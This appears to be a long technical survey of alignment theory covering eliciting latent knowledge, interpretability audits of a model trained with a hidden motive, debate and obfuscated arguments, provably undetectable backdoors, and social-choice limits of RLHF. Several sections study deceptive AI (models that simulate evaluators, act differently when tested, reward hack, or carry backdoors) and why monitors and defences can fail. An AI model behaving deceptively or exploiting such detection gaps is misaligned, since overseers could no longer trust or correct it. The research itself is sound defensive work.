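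The 2018 paper generalises this idea to any observed "auxiliary variable" that affects the sources enough, provided the sources are independent once its value is known. Researchers can also restrict the mixing function, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does by using sparsity, with no need for an auxiliary variable. Both approaches add structure, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) says is necessary to regain identifiability. Even then, a proof may not establish how much data is enough. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that two of the main auxiliary-variable guarantees apply only as the sample size tends to infinity.

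The quality of the evaluator might serve as an auxiliary variable for ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In the code example, engineers of different skill could label the snippets, and the model would be told who was grading. A policy that always simulated one engineer would then lose points. But when asked to answer for an ideal engineer, the model might give the truth or only what the best engineer in training would have said, because both behaviors fit the training data. To choose between them, developers would need a counterpart to the ICA condition that the auxiliary variable affects the sources enough.

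### How much "may output" leaves open

Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but their theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. They define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, the algorithm may output either.

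The theorem therefore concerns what developers can be sure of. A training algorithm might produce an honest model every time even if developers can't prove that it will. The theorem also doesn't specify the probability of getting a simulator, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's argument about shutdown assumes that all reward functions that fit the training data are equally likely.

Real training favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This inductive bias depends on the network's architecture, its earlier training and the learning algorithm. If the bias strongly favours honest reporting, a simulator may be possible in theory but rare in practice. If it favours simulation, correct feedback will not fix that. Developers cannot tell which is the case from the training score, since both kinds of model get full marks. They would need other evidence, such as tests on questions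 whose answers they know but which would have fooled the training evaluator.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers can also look at how a model arrives at its answers. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent only by its policies, so their theorem does not cover a strategy that uses the model's internal activity to choose between agents with equal scores. They suggest this approach as future work. In the code example, a simulator might internally represent a bug as real while calling the code correct. If a tool could reliably detect this, developers could reject the model.

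The tools available in 2026 provide useful evidence but fall well short of this. A language model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

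Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who used the method identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that produced it. Auditors without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The method also found signs that a model suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

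A fivefold improvement can still leave developers with little assurance. If a tool exposed 15% of evaluation simulators and never flagged an honest model, a clean result would raise developers' confidence in a model's honesty from 80% to only about 82%. Real honesty tests might do better or worse than this auditing game, which Anthropic treats as a toy model.

The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes include details absent from the text the model was reading, and similar errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. This is another case of underdetermination,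 because two descriptions might allow equally good reconstructions while only one is accurate.

A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, takes fewer resources. To train one to detect lies, researchers need examples they already know are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses replies in which a model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. It then tests the probes on other types of lies to check whether they detect lying in general or only the type in their training data. Even a probe that does well on these tests may still miss a type of lie that nobody has thought to test.

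Other researchers have reported progress on narrower tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers score it. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, built probes that detect this signal. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. They present the work as preliminary.

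Another approach is to train a separate language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about a model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the written confidence of some oracles does not reflect the uncertainty in their own activations. A developer who asks an oracle whether a model is lying therefore can't rely on the oracle's stated confidence.

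In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that researchers increasingly need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it as it happens. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, but finds them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

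Demand for these methods is growing because models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The UK's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

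### The assumption of a shared vocabulary

Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the values of variables, so their definitions don't cover questions about what causes what. Their results on when honesty and truthfulness coincide hold for "almost all" environments with a single decision and a single reward, where the decision affects only the reward.

The theorem's most important simplification is that the developers and the agent share the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. This leaves out what ARC describes as the core difficulty of ELK, which is learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

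In the code example, the engineer asks whether a snippet is correct, but the system might predict how the program behaves on each input without having a single variable for "correct". Someone would then have to decide which combinations of behaviour count as correct, and several rules could give the same answers for every snippet the engineer understands but different answers for stranger ones. The same choice arises with a tool that translates activations into English.

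The simplification does not weaken the impossibility result, since training for honesty can fail even when everyone shares the same concepts. But it limits what solving the formal problem would achieve. A model that met Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty might still have no honest answer to a question about something missing from its world model.

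## Cryptographic hardness and the explanation of a model's behaviour

Looking inside a model helps an overseer only if they can work out in a reasonable time why it gave a particular answer. Results from cryptography suggest that this may sometimes be impossible, even for someone who can read all of a program's code.

### Two reasons for the same output

For example, if N is prime, then a^N and a leave the same remainder when divided by N, for every whole number a. The Fermat test checks this for some values of a, and any number that fails is certainly not prime. Lecture notes from MIT give the example of 341, or 11 × 31, which passes for a = 2 but fails for a = 3.

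Carmichael numbers pass for every a although they are not prime. A number N passes for every a exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides N − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime qualifies because its only prime factor is N itself. The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, qualifies because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

The test does not show which of these reasons applies. This hardly matters for numbers picked at random, because Carmichael numbers are rare, but it can matter a great deal in a search. A program that searches for multiples of 3 above 3 that pass for every a can find only Carmichael numbers.

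The same problem could arise with an AI system that guards a diamond. Suppose the system searches for a plan that it predicts will result in the camera showing the diamond. It could find a plan that protects the diamond, or one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If no efficient method could tell from the system's calculations which kind of plan it had found, then rewarding honest answers in training would not help, and interpretability tools would also fail, because both depend on such a method existing.

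Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so primality is not quite an example of this. If N is prime, a number's square leaves remainder 1 on division by N only if the number itself leaves remainder 1 or N − 1. The Miller–Rabin test looks for an exception to this rule. For example, 67² = 4,489 leaves remainder 1 on division by 561, but 67 does not leave remainder 1 or 560, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians found this test only in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive it automatically from the Fermat test. Developers might similarly have a model that relies on two mechanisms but have no practical way to find the test that separates them.

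### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate between AI systems was meant to let people check reasoning too long for them to read. The debaters split a claim into subclaims, then split one of those, and continue until they reach one small enough for a human judge to settle. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe a weakness they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

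Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can run the Miller–Rabin test and learn that one of these claims is false, but not which one. Factoring the number reduces to identifying the false claim, because a debater who could always do so could find the smaller prime factor, which is below 2^1024, by halving the range about 1,024 times.

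Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, in which they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments did not look clearly different. Some had around 30 parts and were less than half written out, and an error in any one of many parts could have undermined the whole argument. Whether the argument was honest or obfuscated, the judge saw a long argument that one debater called sound and the other called flawed, and almost every step the judge might check was correct.

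This is experimental evidence of a problem, not an impossibility theorem, but it does show which assumption supported the earlier optimism. Theorists had proved that debate could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters must run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those whose answers have a short proof that a randomised checker can verify.

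### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side does not need to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine and bets that its probability is too high or too low. Human judgement settles the last bet. Earlier rounds compare the estimator's previous probability with what its new ones imply.

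Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of them, it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its expected gain is zero. The estimator can still give the overall claim zero probability of being true, along with a 100% probability that exactly one subclaim is false.

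Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can do this in general using not much more compute than the prover. However, their bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only if the prover splits claims into very few parts.

An honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, an argument might conclude that a drug works because a majority of studies, 8 of 12, find that it does. The conclusion changes only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 8ε, so the chance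 of two or more is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because the conclusion can fail every time even if each step fails only one time in ten.

The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The second figure is no better than choosing at random among ten subclaims in each round.

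The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues does not need stability to stop a dishonest prover. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects them. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it excludes many of the long honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano had in mind, in which every part must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

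An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and fixed it with the definition above, which appears in the July 2026 version.

### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training and stops when it no longer detects signs of training. They define a game for a given class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

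1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either the original function and a random input or the altered function and the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

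The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing it could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, the best defender fails with a probability proportional to dε, up to the 50% that guessing would give. The defender takes a random sample of inputs labelled by the function it received, uses them to predict the answer on the suspect input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample must be small enough to probably miss the inputs the attacker changed. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, samples of about 200 million inputs keep the chance of failure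 to roughly 1 in 67,000.

No defender can do much better, because the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. If the attacker uses only those inputs and changes one label, the altered function belongs to the class just as the original does.

This general method takes exponential time. But if a class has an efficient PAC learner, as parity functions do, the defender can use that learner to make the predictions, which makes the defence efficient. For some classes, the defender does not need to learn anything. A decision tree, for example, tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When every input is equally likely, the defender can reject any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

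If trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the cut-off is 30 questions, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or less than one in a million. If the trigger reaches a shallower leaf in both the original and the altered tree, each leaf fixes at most 29 bits, so the trees disagree on at least 2^−58 of all inputs. When ε is smaller than that, the attacker must almost always use a trigger that reaches a deep leaf, and the defender can detect this by evaluating the tree once.

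### Why no efficient defence covers every circuit

Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size the obfuscator started from.

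The attacker's original function is an obfuscated circuit that produces random-looking bits from a secret key. The altered function contains a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger, and a stored wrong answer for the trigger. The proof moves from one to the other in small steps:

- The trigger is random, so the original function with a random input looks the same as the original function with the trigger.
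- Replacing the full key with the punctured key and the stored correct answer leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the obfuscator hides the replacement.
- Without the full key, the correct answer on the trigger looks like a coin flip, so nobody can efficiently tell whether the stored answer is right or wrong.

A defender who could win would therefore break either the obfuscator or the random-looking function. The impossibility is a worst-case result and holds only if both are secure. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Ball and colleagues also prove limits on external filters that are weaker than the model they guard.

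Much is unknown about the classes between decision trees and general circuits. Kearns and Valiant's theorem implies that Boolean formulas are hard to learn if RSA is secure, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether these formulas are also hard to defend. They do prove, in a model where programs can consult a shared random function, that defence can be easier than learning.

### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

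The Alignment Research Center is more hopeful. In its *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman conjectures that when a circuit does something that would be an outrageous coincidence for a random circuit, there is a short explanation that a computer can check.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. We would expect about 1,000 of those inputs to give such an output, and the chance that none do is about e^−1024, or 10^−445. A circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

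Neyman conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and polynomial-length advice, accepts every circuit with the property when given suitable advice for that circuit, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The 1% allowance matters because if the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacked the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that no-answers to problems in NP also have short, checkable proofs. Most complexity theorists doubt this.

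The link to NP comes from a reduction that turns any circuit C into a reversible circuit acting on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The reversible circuit leaves z unchanged if C(x) is 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) is 0. It has the surprising property exactly when C is unsatisfiable, meaning that no x makes C(x) equal to 1. A footnote in Neyman's post has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable", but the hardness claim is right.

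The conjecture is compatible with the backdoor theorem because it requires only that the advice exists, not that anyone can find it quickly. In the backdoor construction, the full secret key would explain everything, but the defender doesn't have it because the attacker kept it.

Neyman expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Later in 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* described a more concrete goal, which is to predict a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

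The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports progress on this for a simple type of network, averaged over random weights. Trained weights are not random, and explaining them requires finding the structure that training put there. As of June 2026, ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind. It had also mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, the attempt to flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Nobody had yet turned that problem into a precise conjecture.

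### Would training produce anything this hard?

Applying these results to ordinary models requires assuming that training can produce structure as hard to explain as a deliberately obfuscated circuit. No theorem settles whether training can do this. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that training would produce their construction, but much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in some looser sense. In the physics debates, people produced hard-to-check arguments without any cryptography, though they were trying to win. The assumption is unnecessary if the threat is a person who can access the weights and obfuscate them deliberately.

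The positive results also need careful interpretation, because they rely on a random trigger and a deceptive model may not misbehave on random inputs. A defence based on learning is also less reassuring when learning produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the depth check does for decision trees.

Developers could also drop the assumption that the defender sees only the finished model. In the backdoor game, a defender with the full key would easily spot the trigger. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope that monitoring training could serve the same purpose as the key, by recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. They consider this necessary because most cryptographers believe obfuscation is possible, and in the worst case obfuscation would defeat any analysis of the weights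 alone.

### What happens if the cryptography fails

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on different mathematics and are not affected. The companies did not name the affected systems, so the announcement does not show whether any assumption used here is false.

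A cryptographic break would affect some of these results more than others. The RSA example in debate and Kearns and Valiant's proof that formulas are hard to learn would no longer hold if someone found an efficient way to factor large numbers. The backdoor theorem relies on one-way functions rather than on factoring in particular, and these could still exist if any single cryptographic system failed, because another system could supply them. Obfuscation is more vulnerable because the 2021 construction that Christiano and colleagues cite needs several specific assumptions to hold. The defences for learnable classes and decision trees and the theorem about prover-estimator debate use no cryptographic assumptions.

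The reduction turns a successful defender into an attack on the cryptography, but it does not work in the other direction, so breaking a cipher would not by itself give overseers a way to detect backdoors.

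## Combining the preferences of many people

An overseer who fully understood a model would still have to decide how it should behave, and people disagree about that. RLHF resolves their disagreements by fitting one reward model to everybody's judgements. Several researchers have used theorems from voting theory to argue that no such method can be fair to everyone.

### Annotators as voters

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a transitive group ranking. Such a rule must have a dictator if it works for every combination of rankings (unrestricted domain), ranks one alternative above another whenever everyone does (unanimity), and orders each pair using only how individuals order that pair (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

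We can apply the theorem to RLHF by treating the annotators as voters and the possible responses to a prompt as candidates. The reward model scores each response, and the order of the scores is the group ranking. This is an instantiation, because fitting a reward model is already a rule of the kind Arrow studied, as long as each annotator has a complete ranking of the responses.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this voting rule ranks responses by their Borda score. Suppose developers draw pairs of responses at random from some distribution and ask annotators to compare them. Let P(y ≻ z) be the fraction of annotators who prefer y to z, with P(y ≻ y) set to one half. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over responses z drawn from the same distribution. If every response is equally likely to be drawn, this score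 gives the same order as the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

The reward model r is a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that a fraction σ(r(y) − r(z)) of annotators prefer y to z, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Training minimises the usual logistic loss. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the average over z of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z).

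At the minimum this average is zero, so the Borda score of y equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)). That average is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each response any score, and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite scores. Under those assumptions, the fitted ranking is transitive, satisfies unanimity and treats all annotators alike, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

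### A response that changes the winner

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives A 3 × 2 = 6 points, B 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and C 2 points. B wins, but without C, A would beat B by three votes to two.

Arrow's independence condition concerns different sets of rankings of the same responses, and the rule violates it too. If the three annotators ranked the responses A, C, B instead, every annotator would still order A and B the same way, but B would drop to 4 points and A would win.

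With equal sampling, the fitted rewards are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They imply that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Further training can magnify the small difference in reward between A and B. The usual RLHF objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly reward affects the probabilities. If A and B were equally likely at first and β is 10, B becomes about 21 times as likely as A.

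Violating independence is not always a fault. B is a reasonable compromise because every annotator ranks it first or second, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and cite the criticism that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones.

A more serious problem for language models is that the winner depends on how often developers sample C. If w is C's share of the sampled responses, A's Borda score minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5w, so B wins exactly when C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. The list of candidates in an election is usually settled in public, whereas C's share may depend on how many paraphrases of the same answer a model happened to generate.

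Procaccia and colleagues proved that a modified loss, which gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, limits this effect. Developers must still choose how to measure similarity between responses. They could also replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues say is common in practice. This leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. The rule would choose A here, with or without C, but by Arrow's theorem it must violate one of the conditions in other cases.

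### Is universal alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that there is "no unique voting protocol to universally align AI systems" through democratic processes. He calls a process democratic if it treats every annotator equally. But the Borda rule treats annotators equally, so Arrow's theorem cannot rule out such a process. It shows only that the process must fail another condition, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

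Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that no rule can always respect unanimity while giving each of two people the final say over one pair of alternatives that is private to them. Suppose Ann ranks three outputs 3, 1, 2 from best to worst and decides between 1 and 3, while Bob ranks them 1, 2, 3 and decides between 2 and 3. Ann's right rules out output 1, and Bob's rules out output 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, so unanimity rules out output 2, and the rule has no output left to choose.

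Mishra's own illustration gives the second person the ranking 2, 3, 1. This ranking creates no conflict, because output 2 respects both rights and the only unanimous preference is for output 3 over output 1. The theorem is sound, but it is relevant only if everyone must share one output. A model that gives different users different answers can respect each person's choice about their own answer. It may then violate unanimity, but only if people also care about what the model tells others. Mishra similarly recommends aligning models with particular groups, and also recommends disclosing the voting rule publicly.

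### What happens without Arrow's assumptions

Mishra's argument from Arrow's theorem depends on three modelling assumptions: annotators supply only rankings, any combination of rankings can occur, and the result must be a single deterministic ranking. Dropping any one of these assumptions gives a possibility result.

If annotators can score responses on a common scale, developers can rank the responses by total score. This ranking is always transitive, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the order of any two responses depends only on the scores given to those two. However, it is hard to know whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

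Ordinary comparisons do not supply such scores. If 60% of annotators choose A over B, the data may look the same whether the other 40% object mildly or strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one is enough to identify the distribution of preferences. They also report that the time an annotator takes to choose may indicate how strongly the annotator feels.

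Restricting the possible rankings also helps. Suppose that responses differ only in how cautious they are and that everyone prefers responses closer to their own ideal. If five annotators have ideals of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 on a scale of caution, a majority prefers a response at 3 to any that is more cautious, because the annotators at 1, 2 and 3 all prefer it. The annotators at 3, 6 and 9 likewise prefer it to any that is less cautious. With an odd number of annotators, majority voting on such a scale always gives a transitive ranking if no annotator is indifferent between two responses.

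Real responses differ in more than one way, which can break this pattern. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy, another only about brevity, and a third only about politeness. Response X scores 3, 1 and 2 on these qualities, Y scores 2, 3 and 1, and Z scores 1, 2 and 3. Two annotators prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, which is called a majority cycle or Condorcet cycle.

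Developers can deal with cycles by letting the model choose at random. Mishra gives an example in which 30% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. He uses it to show that voting rules disagree, but he swaps the two rules' winners. Response 2 wins if the most first places decides, and response 1 wins if response 3, which has the fewest first places, is eliminated first. The rankings also form a majority cycle, in which response 1 beats 2 by 10 percentage points, 2 beats 3 by 50, and 3 beats 1 by 40.

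A model that gives response 1 with probability 50%, response 2 with probability 40% and response 3 with probability 10% ties with each response on average, so no other policy can beat it on average. Against response 1, for example, it loses 10 points 40% of the time and gains 40 points 10% of the time. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by majority, as A does in the earlier example, the lottery always chooses it, so removing C would not change the result.

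Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against other policies to produce the preferred response. In the version without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result for each prompt is exactly the maximal lottery.

Halpern and colleagues also report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues about how much average welfare each method can lose. It assumes that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and makes noisy comparisons. Let η measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. For large η, the best policy can provide at least about η times as much average welfare as the one RLHF selects. Nash learning limits this factor to about η/2, and no method can do better when each annotator supplies one anonymous comparison. However, under Nash learning, two users who ask the same question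 may receive different answers by chance.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a theorem similar to Arrow's applies even to rules that select one winner, or a set of acceptable winners, instead of a full ranking.

### How common are majority cycles?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, a reward model can match the majority's preference on every pair of responses exactly when there is no majority cycle. They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

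The simplest version of their result assumes that each annotator is equally likely to have any ranking. Three such annotators form a cycle over three given responses with probability 12/216, or 1/18. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a weight λᵢ, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, so each added response has a real chance of being ranked above any existing one.

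This extension is less damaging to reward models than it sounds, because a reward model can still represent the preferences of the whole population perfectly. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks i above j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of log λᵢ. The cycles appear because Liu and colleagues take the majority vote of a panel, which can differ from the population's majority by chance. For a fixed set of responses with different weights λ, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the panel grows.

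Under the theorem, a single cycle among thousands of responses is also a failure, even if a reward model matches the majority on nearly every pair. But a population can have real cycles, as in Mishra's example, and adding annotators won't remove them.

Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that a response preferred by a majority to every other becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly like 1/√n. When none exists and there are no ties, Nash learning spreads probability over several responses, while fully optimised RLHF tends to settle on one.

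Whether a reward model encounters a cycle also depends on which responses it can distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next by two to one. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the three comparisons must add up to zero around the cycle, but here they add up to 3 log 2. If the model cannot distinguish two of the responses, the cycle may disappear, but the model loses information about what people prefer. In tests on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest for representations with an intermediate level of detail.

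### When one formula scores every response

The Borda result assumes that each response can be scored independently. Real reward models must score responses that were not in their training data, so they compute scores from features with a shared formula. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies the linear case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove there that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate unanimity. The model may score b above a even though every annotator prefers a.

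In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a single annotator and a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose three responses have two features each, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator's true weights are (0.5, 1). The annotator scores a at 0.5, b at 0 and c at 0.05, and so prefers c to b. If the fitted weights must have length one, the loss is lowest at about (0.998, 0.055). These weights give c a score of −0.094, which is below b's score of 0.

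This happens because a is much further from b and c than b and c are from each other. The comparisons that involve a therefore have more influence on the loss, and the model puts nearly all its limited weight on them. Disagreement among annotators has a similar effect even without an explicit limit on the weights. If some annotators prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large gap in either direction produces a large loss, which keeps the weights small.

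Thousands of annotators will rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A response could then receive a higher reward than another despite being worse on every principle.

They prove that the problem persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of fixed width with bounded weights. These are worst-case results. For polynomials of degree d, they first fix the degree and then choose where to place d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 when d is 10. A model flexible enough to give each of those responses its own score would respect unanimity on them.

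Developers can also change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the difference vectors between compared responses have the same length and point evenly in all directions. The model can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. Their method fills the ranking from the top, preferring responses that win more pairwise contests. It accepts only placements that a linear model can produce without violating unanimity. The method satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, provided each annotator's own ranking fits a linear model. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that condition by adding a separate correction to each response's score. The corrections are not available for new responses, but on one dataset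 the linear part alone produced about 16% fewer violations than ordinary fitting. They also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' impossibility proof, which they say can be corrected without changing the result.

### Learning from a sample of people and questions

Arrow's theorem assumes everyone's preferences are known, whereas RLHF samples a few people's opinions on a few questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this sampling with random pairs of a person and an issue. The training method must choose a policy from a permitted set, and each policy ranks the possible outcomes of every issue.

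When each issue has only two outcomes, majority voting works well. The policy that agrees with the most sampled opinions comes close to the best possible agreement with the population, given a sample size roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the permitted policies.

Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for three or more outcomes, in which the conditions must hold with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. The method's input does not identify who holds which opinion, so there can be no dictator. In place of Arrow's ban on dictators, Qiu requires the method to reach a definite verdict on any two outcomes unless the population is evenly split between them.

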